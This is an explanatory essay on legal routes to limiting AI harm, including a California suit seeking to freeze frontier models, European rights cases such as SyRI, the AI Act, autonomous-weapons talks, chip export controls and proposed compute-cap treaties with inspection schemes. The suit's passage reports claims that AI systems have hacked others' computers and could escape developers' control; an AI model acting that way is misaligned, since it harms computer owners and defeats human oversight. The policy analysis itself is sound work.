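On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

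They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets claimants bring in other laws. If a business practice breaks another law, it can also count as unfair competition, and a court can order the company to stop. The argument runs as follows:

1. The companies' conduct endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their property, such as computer systems.
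2. Conduct of that kind is a public nuisance.
3. A business practice that creates a public nuisance is unlawful, so the court can forbid it under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves, and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The claim about hacking is probably the strongest because such hacking has already happened.

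Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also quotes a warning in Anthropic's share registration documents that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But a forecast about AI as a whole doesn't show that any one company's next model is likely to cause harm.

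The nonprofits also need standing. Since 2004, private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to threats from AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits therefore have a plausible claim to standing, as long as the spending was not merely preparation for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court's 2021 limit on suits over future harm applies only in federal courts, so the nonprofits have a reason to prefer a state court.

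The remedy may be the largest obstacle. An injunction must state clearly what the defendant may not do, so a judge would have to decide when routine use of AI to write code becomes self-improvement, or when a better chatbot becomes a step towards superintelligence. California courts can also decline to grant an injunction under this law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy better left to a legislature or agency. A request to halt frontier AI would be an obvious case for declining. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, would be easier to write and enforce.

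However, a court order could restrain the companies together, which they can't easily arrange themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. An injunction would restrain all five defendants without them having to agree, although developers outside the case could carry on. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from the defendants.

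### Promises, warnings and silence

Critics can object that consumer protection law punishes safety promises more readily than silence. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous chatbots. One publishes a safety policy and promises to spend a share of its computing power on safety research but falls short, while the other publishes nothing. A deception claim is much easier to bring against the first company, even though the second may have done less to protect its users.

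The suits against OpenAI support this objection. The eight states use OpenAI's unfulfilled research pledge against it, which they could not do if it had never made the pledge. Frank warnings are also legally risky, because the nonprofits use executives' statements about catastrophe as evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI company to make fewer promises and give fewer warnings, which would leave the public knowing less about the risks.

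Deception law covers some omissions. If a company sells a chatbot as a study aid for children and knows that it often discusses self-harm with them, leaving that out can mislead parents as much as a false statement. But an omission is harder to challenge when the company has made few claims that the missing fact would correct.

The better reply relies on the unfairness test. Suppose the silent company's lack of an age check leads to 40 serious injuries a year, each costing $1 million. An age check would cost the company $5 million and cause adult users inconvenience worth $10 million. Going without the check therefore saves $15 million but causes $40 million in injuries, so the benefits don't outweigh the harm. Parents also couldn't reasonably avoid a danger that nobody had told them about. The state would find this harder to prove if the company had warned them clearly, so under the unfairness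 test a company can have a stronger defence if it warns honestly than if it stays silent.

The objection still has some force, because a state can often prove deception with an advertisement and a test result, whereas the company holds most of the evidence about injuries and the cost of safeguards. Attorneys general with limited budgets will therefore tend to sue companies that have made promises. Mandatory disclosure can reduce this bias because companies can no longer choose to say nothing.

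An unfairness claim is less useful against catastrophic risk. The state would have to show that a practice is likely to injure consumers and that its benefits don't outweigh the injury. There is no agreed figure for the chance that the next model will help someone cause a pandemic, and many of the victims would never have used the model.

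## Human rights law and the protection of the individual

Human rights law can help people who never bought or used an AI system, because their case depends on what happened to them and whether the state can justify it. A benefits claimant whom an algorithm marks as a likely fraudster has no contract with the algorithm's developer and has usually suffered no injury that product liability law would compensate. The claimant may still have a case under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces this treaty, which binds 46 European states.

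### The steps of a claim

Claims over surveillance and profiling usually rely on Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A court works through them in order:

1. Interference. Did the state intrude on the right? Collecting or linking personal data can be enough, even if nobody acts on the result.
2. Basis in law. Did a law permit the intrusion, and was it clear enough for people to foresee how officials would use it?
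3. Legitimate aim. Article 8 lists the acceptable ones, which include national security, preventing crime and the country's economic well-being.
4. Proportionality. Was the intrusion suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it and not excessive? The Strasbourg court asks whether the measure answers a "pressing social need" and strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the individual's.
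5. Remedy. If the state fails at any of steps two to four, the court can declare a violation, award compensation or, in many national systems, set the measure aside.

Suppose a city links the welfare and water records of 50,000 households to find people who falsely claim to live alone. The measure is suitable only if water use really reveals how many people live in a home. It is unnecessary if the city could find the same fraud by checking the few hundred claims that already look inconsistent. Even if no milder method works, exposing 50,000 households to recover €100,000 may be excessive. The claimant has to show the interference, and the city then has to justify it. (A few rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no such balancing.)

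### How the duty reaches companies

The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states, so nobody can sue a company at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. But a state can't escape its duties by outsourcing the work. If a city pays a contractor to score benefit claimants, the city remains responsible for the scoring.

For other private conduct, human rights law relies on positive obligations, which require the state to protect people from one another. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had read an engineer's personal messages and dismissed him. The Strasbourg court held that Romania had breached Article 8 because its courts had failed to protect his privacy. The employer was not a party to the case.

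These rights mostly bind companies through ordinary statutes, such as equality law, which applies directly to employers. In the EU, a neutral-looking rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This is close to the proportionality test for states, but applied to a company. In 2020, a court in Bologna applied equality law to Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders. The system marked down riders who missed a booked shift, even if they had been ill or on strike, and the company had to pay €50,000 to the unions that sued.

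Data protection law also applies to companies directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In another case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled in 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If the credit agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator had to weigh that claim against her right.

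### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is the clearest example of a court applying the steps of a rights claim to a government algorithm.

Public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, jointly requested a SyRI project for a chosen area. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, housing, education, debts and benefits. Software replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. If someone's record matched the model, analysts at the social affairs ministry recovered the name and could issue a risk report. The report marked the person as worth investigating but imposed no penalty.

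Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, brought the case, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (2020). Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, supported them. A note by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes his warning to the court about threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

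The court accepted the state's argument that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and even a pressing social need, which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* described as somewhat disappointing. But the court ruled that the legislation was disproportionate because it did not strike a fair balance between finding fraud and protecting private life. It added that a government has a special responsibility for that balance when it introduces new technology. Because the state lost on proportionality, the court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a proper basis in law.

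Secrecy weighed heavily in this result. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because, it said, fraudsters would adapt to them. People named in a risk report might never learn of it, and had little chance of contesting it if they did. The court could not check the state's assurances about how the model worked either. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, so the court saw a danger that the system would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud, though it did not find that this had happened. Because the state had to justify the interference, the missing information counted against it, whereas in an ordinary negligence suit it would usually have hurt the claimants.

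The claimants also didn't have to identify anyone SyRI had wrongly accused. They challenged the legislation itself, and the court held that the law had no binding force because it violated Article 8. ESCR-Net and ASIL describe the outcome as an order to stop using the system. The government did not appeal.

The ruling left the state free to try again with better safeguards. In 2024, the Dutch parliament passed a broader law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing among public bodies and some private ones. A proportionality judgment concerns one measure and its safeguards, so opponents of a new system have to bring a new challenge.

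### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, produced the 1950 treaty that SyRI's opponents relied on. In September 2024 it opened a new treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law.

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each state to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, the state must address the risks to human rights either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen. Norway and the EU chose the first, which the EU says it will carry out through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose the second.

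The two options may differ little in practice. The law scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds them hard to tell apart, partly because the treaty's explanatory report allows states to rely on voluntary measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the lack of clarity could undermine the treaty's purpose because the private sector develops and uses so much AI.

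Earlier drafts were stricter. Stoyanova shows that the first ones covered both public and private actors and gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as seeing the relevant records and having a human review a decision. They also set out levels of risk, with bans at the highest level. The negotiators removed the risk levels first, and a draft of July 2023 dropped direct regulation of companies and most of the specific rights. Civil society groups blamed the changes on the influence of countries outside the Council of Europe, especially the United States. The negotiations were confidential, so nobody can document which state asked for which change.

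The exemptions are also wide. A state need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption. That fairly describes the new treaty's duties, but the older European Convention still applies to intelligence agencies. National defence is outside the treaty, and states discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks. Research is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

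A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the member states, oversees the treaty. It can discuss problems, make recommendations and help states settle disputes. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. It is not a court, and individuals can't bring complaints to it. They have to use national channels instead. Each state must let affected people complain to a competent authority and must set up an independent oversight body with adequate powers.

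As of late October 2026, the treaty was not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three. Once the treaty has the ratifications it needs, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Switzerland won't have ratified by that December, because its Federal Office of Communications expects to consult on the necessary legislation only in spring 2027.

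The treaty would create no new human rights even if it entered into force, as its explanatory report makes clear. Stoyanova nevertheless thinks the treaty could influence the courts, because the Strasbourg court often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention. For example, a judge in a case like SyRI could cite the new treaty's requirement that people receive enough information to contest a decision. This use is plausible, but it depends on someone bringing the case.

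### Two traditions in the AI Act

The EU's declaration means that it will implement a human rights treaty through a law modelled on product safety. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two EU legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights protection. They argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. Their analysis draws on three themes from research on law and technology: how technology tends to change faster than law, how regulators' framing of a problem affects regulation, and path dependence in institutions. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the draft Act a "legal medley" and proposed changes to its text.

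The most important difference is in how the two frameworks treat errors that remain after a company has done its best. A product safety regulator expects some such errors. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks, then judge whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A court hearing a rights claim instead asks whether the state or company wronged a particular person.

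Suppose a welfare agency screens one million honest claimants and 10,000 dishonest ones. The software wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest claimants and catches 90 percent of the dishonest ones:

- honest people flagged: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000
- dishonest people flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- share of flagged people who are honest: 10,000 ÷ 19,000 ≈ 53 percent

A product safety regulator might accept the 1 percent error rate, especially if human caseworkers make more mistakes. If an update halves the rate, 5,000 fewer people face a false suspicion, and the regulator can reasonably call the system safer, even though each of the other 5,000 is still falsely suspected.

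However, a rights court would not treat every false flag as a violation. If a flag leads only to a letter asking for a payslip, the intrusion is small and probably proportionate. But if the agency stops a family's benefits for six months without giving a reason, the low error rate is a poor defence. Rights law also allows for mistakes, but a court considers how serious each one is for the person affected and whether that person can get it corrected.

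The word "proportionate" also means different things in the traditions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), examining the draft Act's rules on acceptable risk, note that the Act aims for "a proportionate regulatory burden". That burden falls on the companies that must comply. In a rights case, the court weighs the burden on the individual, and the burden on the authority is only one consideration.

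Stoyanova sees another difficulty with the Act's test for high-risk systems. A provider that relies on the exemption for systems without significant risk has to consider fundamental rights as well as health and safety. But an intrusion on privacy violates a right only if it is disproportionate, which depends on the circumstances. Software that sorts asylum applications, for example, might be harmless if officials read every file but harmful if they skip those at the bottom. The provider has to make this judgment before the software is in use. Stoyanova therefore doubts that the Framework Convention is weaker merely because it has no risk categories.

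### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 is the part of the AI Act that looks most like rights law. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do so for most of the uses listed in Annex III, but not for critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do so only when they use a system to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance.

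The bank that bought the CV-screening tool from the Lyon company needs no assessment for it, because the bank is private and recruitment is not one of the two uses. A public hospital that buys the same tool does need one. The bank would also need an assessment for an AI system it used to decide who gets a loan. A rejected applicant has the same interest in equal treatment at the bank as at the hospital, so the distinction depends more on the employer's status than on the risk to the applicant.

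In the assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template questionnaire. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

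These are modest demands. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to justify the system as necessary, look for a less intrusive alternative, consult the people affected or wait for approval. Oxford Law Blogs points out that only a summary goes into the EU database and that the procedure is far from "a full adversarial rights test". The Act's 2024 text also omits Article 27 from the list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million, leaving any penalty to national law. The duty will apply from December 2027, following this summer's postponement of the high-risk rules.

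A new version of SyRI would probably need such an assessment. The agency could list discrimination against poor neighbourhoods as a risk, name an official to oversee the system, submit the form and start using the system. The assessment would still have some value to claimants. The agency could hardly deny later that it knew of a risk it had recorded, and a claimant's lawyer could use the assessment to show what the agency had failed to weigh.

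The Act also gives individuals some rights. They can complain to a market surveillance authority and, after certain high-risk decisions, obtain an explanation from the deployer. It doesn't give them a right to compensation, so they have to seek that under data protection or equality law.

### People whom averages hide

The case for using rights law is strongest when errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose the welfare agency's software wrongly flags 10,000 honest claimants, and 6,000 of them belong to a minority that makes up a tenth of all honest claimants:

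| Group | Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 100,000 | 6,000 | 6 percent |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 4,000 | 0.44 percent |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 percent |

The overall rate is still 1 percent, but a member of the minority is more than 13 times as likely to face a false accusation. A rule that limits only the overall rate would not address this gap. Equality law could require the agency to justify it. A carefully written product rule can also cover such gaps, but the AI Act sets no numerical limit on them. A court that hears a discrimination claim has to decide whether the gap is lawful.

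Rights law can also protect a single person whose case would never show up in statistics, and it doesn't depend on financial loss. But somebody has to sue, and most of the 10,000 would not know that software had flagged them. The SyRI case avoided this problem because Dutch law lets organisations bring claims in the general interest. Where the law requires an individual victim to bring the claim, the same system might run for years without a challenge.

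### Future and widely shared harm

Critics of the rights approach object that it works poorly for harm that has not happened yet or that is spread thinly over many people. If AI-generated propaganda slightly degrades public debate for 60 million citizens, the total effect may be serious, but no single citizen can easily show an interference with a right. In a catastrophe, the interference would be extreme, but nobody can say beforehand who the victims will be.

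According to Stoyanova, a 2020 preparatory study for the Framework Convention listed four legal gaps that a treaty could fill, including systemic harm and harm across borders. Most of the final text concerns the other two, making existing obligations more concrete and stating principles specific to AI.

Positive obligations partly answer the objection, because a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a danger it knows about. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum around it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The Strasbourg court held that Turkey should have regulated the site and protected the residents. By the same reasoning, a government might breach the right to life by doing nothing after its own testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen. But the court ruled 11 years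 after the explosion. A ruling after a pandemic would do little for most of the victims, although earlier rulings may push governments to act in time.

The court has gone further on climate change, where the harm is widespread and largely in the future. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), it held that Switzerland had breached Article 8 by failing to set up an adequate framework for cutting emissions, including numerical limits. Under the ruling, a group can sometimes sue over a shared danger even when its members can't. The court let an association of older women bring the claim but rejected the complaints of four members, who had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough.

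The climate case is a useful precedent for catastrophic AI risk, but it relied on decades of measurements and broad scientific agreement about what emissions do. Experts disagree far more about how likely an AI catastrophe is and which safeguards would prevent it, so a court would find it harder to rule that a government had done too little. The European Convention also mainly protects people within a state's jurisdiction, and the United States is not a party to it. A claimant could therefore challenge France's regulation of a laboratory in Paris at the Strasbourg court, but not the United States' regulation of one in San Francisco.

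## Arms control and limits between states

European product law and the European Court of Human Rights can do little about a dangerous model that a company in San Francisco trains and never releases, but other governments may still fear it. Arms control is the law states use to limit one another, and it can apply to what a country builds or owns before any sale, use or injury.

### The parts of a limit

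The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to deal with phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. It does so in five steps:

1. Definition. The treaty lists phosgene by name among the chemicals it controls.
2. Threshold. A site counts if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, so a laboratory with a flask does not.
3. Declaration. The government reports the site to an international organisation in The Hague. Other regimes require a licence instead, which means asking before acting.
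4. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Above 200 tonnes a year, international inspectors may visit. Any member can also demand an inspection of a site it suspects.
5. Response to a breach. Members can suspend a state's rights, as they did with Syria in 2021, or take the matter to the UN Security Council.

Arms control places the duty on the state, which then has to pass laws that bind its own factories. Attempts to apply this method to AI are at very different stages. States negotiating over autonomous weapons are still arguing about what to limit. American chip controls have a definition, a threshold and licences, but the countries they target never agreed to them. A few proposed treaties on advanced AI contain all five parts, but no state has signed one.

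### Autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act leaves military AI to international law, but no treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. The general laws of war still apply, so an army may not attack civilians with any weapon, or launch an attack whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its military advantage.

Talks on a specific instrument take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention is a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

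On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, finds it unclear which components this wording covers. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts this because components can operate together while being much more loosely connected. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance. A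 radar that could feed data to such a weapon might need the legal review that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

The word "capable" in the description helps with verification, however. Suppose a drone has a setting that makes it wait for an operator's approval before it fires. An inspector examining the drone in a depot can't tell which setting the army will use in battle, but a definition based on capability covers the drone either way. The drawback is that it also covers weapons that an army always keeps under human control, and armies will resist restrictions on those.

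The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a working paper for the experts' last session (ICRC (2026)), called the draft's definition "workable and principled" and urged states to keep its prohibitions. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting all others to targets that are military by nature. That rule would allow an attack on a tank, but not on a bridge that matters only because soldiers are crossing it.

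Before the convention's review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

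*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates reportedly said in private. News agencies' accounts of the outcome agree with his.

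States now have until 2028 to work out an instrument. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding, whether it will forbid anything or only restate existing law, or exactly which systems it will cover. Any state can veto the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The pessimistic view seems more accurate, because states had already discussed the subject for more than a decade.

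Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention. Opponents of landmines did this in 1997, after the same convention had restricted the mines but not banned them. Their treaty led dozens of countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stricter than anything Russia would accept in Geneva, and would at first bind mainly countries that are not leading the development of these weapons.

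### Chips

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or services abroad without a licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used such controls to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. It doesn't need China's consent, because it also claims authority under its own law over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

The Commerce Department's export agency extended the controls on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the earlier rules, a company now needs a licence for the following:

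- Sending advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this has applied since 2023, even if the company's office is somewhere else.
- Sending the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world, if the sender knows that it will supply significant computing power to such companies.
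- Starting to supply that power from chips already abroad. A data centre that did so before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the sender reports the transaction.

Officials decide applications concerning these data centres case by case, so a licence requirement is not a ban. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for direct sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips.

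"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips.

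Before this rule, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes how Nscale, a British company, ran the chips in Norway for a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a B200 scores about 36,000, so 2,000 of them total about 72 million, six times the new limit. The agency also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

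Other forms of evasion involve deceit, since a buyer can hide its owner behind an intermediary, or a dealer can order chips for a permitted country and ship them on. The rule therefore requires sellers to investigate customers and their owners. A seller can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability. A customer might also spread its work over several data centres to stay below the limit at each, so if the sites are networked to work as one, the rule counts them together. Customers could still run separate tasks at unconnected sites.

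An exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, may be harder to police. The agency considers these systems less of a security threat, but the chips that run them can also train language models. A data centre would have to know what its customers are computing, and cloud companies often promise not to look.

The controls have a more basic gap as a limit on dangerous AI, because they restrict who gets computing power but not what an American company may train with it. They also change with US policy. A January 2025 rule would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled the export of some models' weights. Four months later, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it has now repealed most of it, including the control on weights.

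### Two proposed treaties

A treaty could limit all its members, including those that lead in AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects such AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and drafted a milder plan that would let developers continue unless auditors judged the risk unacceptable.

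| Term | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield, Martin and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training above 10^24 operations forbidden, with monitoring from 10^22 | A computing threshold above which strict oversight begins |
| What inspectors check | Where AI chips are, what they compute, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research | Models, information security and the developer's internal governance |
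| Who checks | A technical body of a coalition led by the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
| If a developer crosses the threshold | It has broken the agreement | It faces audits, and the institutes can order a pause |

A fixed cap requires less agreement between states than a risk assessment does. Chinese and American inspectors could dispute for months whether a model is dangerous, but they can count chips without agreeing about risk. Assessing risk also requires auditors to examine the model itself, and a government that regards its best models as military assets may refuse to give a rival's experts access.

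The cap is far more demanding, though, because companies would have to give up most of what they now plan to build. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the leading developers passed it years ago. Scholefield and colleagues ask for less, and a government could join their plan even if it doubted that catastrophe was likely. But their plan depends on institutes being willing to stop a popular product on uncertain evidence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

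### What a training run looks like from outside

Take a cap of 10^26 operations, a figure the United States used in a 2023 reporting rule. Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and that a training run uses 40 percent of that speed, the rest going on delays such as waiting for data:

- operations per chip per day: 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19
- chip-days needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million
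- time on 30,000 chips: 2.9 million ÷ 30,000 ≈ 96 days

A site like this would be hard to hide from inspectors. Each chip might draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the building would need some 42 megawatts for three months, about as much as a small town. It would also need a large grid connection and a cooling plant visible from the air. Nvidia and its few competitors could tell inspectors where they had sent the chips, and inspectors could compare serial numbers.

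Inspectors looking at a data center from outside couldn't tell whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the log and the records matched.

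Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run used 30,000 of a company's 300,000 chips, each chip sampled would have a 10 percent chance of being one of them. A sample of 50 would have a 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, chance of missing the run. This works only if the developer can't tamper with the records and the company has declared all its chips. The method also needs protected software on the chips, and nobody has tested it between rival states.

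More efficient training weakens any fixed cap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would get much easier to build:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 30,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 96 days |
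|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 96 days | 30,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 12 days | 3,750 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 days | 470 |

After four years, 470 chips in an ordinary office building could do what once took a site the size of a factory. The estimate has wide margins of error in both directions, and some improvements only work at large scale. But if the true rate were half the estimate, the cap would still fail, though it would take longer.

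Scher and colleagues try to address this in two ways. Their agreement would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a monitored facility. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden group of 16 would need about five years to reach their limit of 10^24 operations. But after four years of progress at the rate above, the same group could match a model trained at that limit in about 28 days. They would therefore also forbid research that makes AI training more efficient.

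This ban closes the gap in theory, but it is the hardest part to verify. A better training method may start as a page of mathematics, which no satellite or electricity meter can detect, so inspectors would have to depend on interviews and whistleblowers. Lowering the training cap each year would be easier to check, but the cap would then apply to more and more universities and ordinary companies. It also wouldn't limit how much more work a developer can get from a finished model by running more copies of it.

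### The nuclear comparison

Most plans of this kind borrow from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

Like plutonium, chips are physical and countable, and few companies can make the best ones. Those companies depend on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML, so a state that wanted a secret supply would have to reproduce one of the world's most complicated industries. In this respect AI may be easier to control than nuclear weapons were, since many countries have uranium in the ground.

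Unlike plutonium, a finished model can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If someone steals or publishes it, inspectors may not know who has it, even if they can account for every chip. Chip controls can then affect only how many copies someone can run and how fast.

A second difficulty is that almost all advanced chips do ordinary commercial work, so a strict limit would cost far more than restrictions on uranium enrichment ever did. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring enrichment, since most reactors use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, whereas bombs usually need about 90 percent. A chip has no such physical sign of its purpose, so inspections would reach into hospitals' and banks' data.

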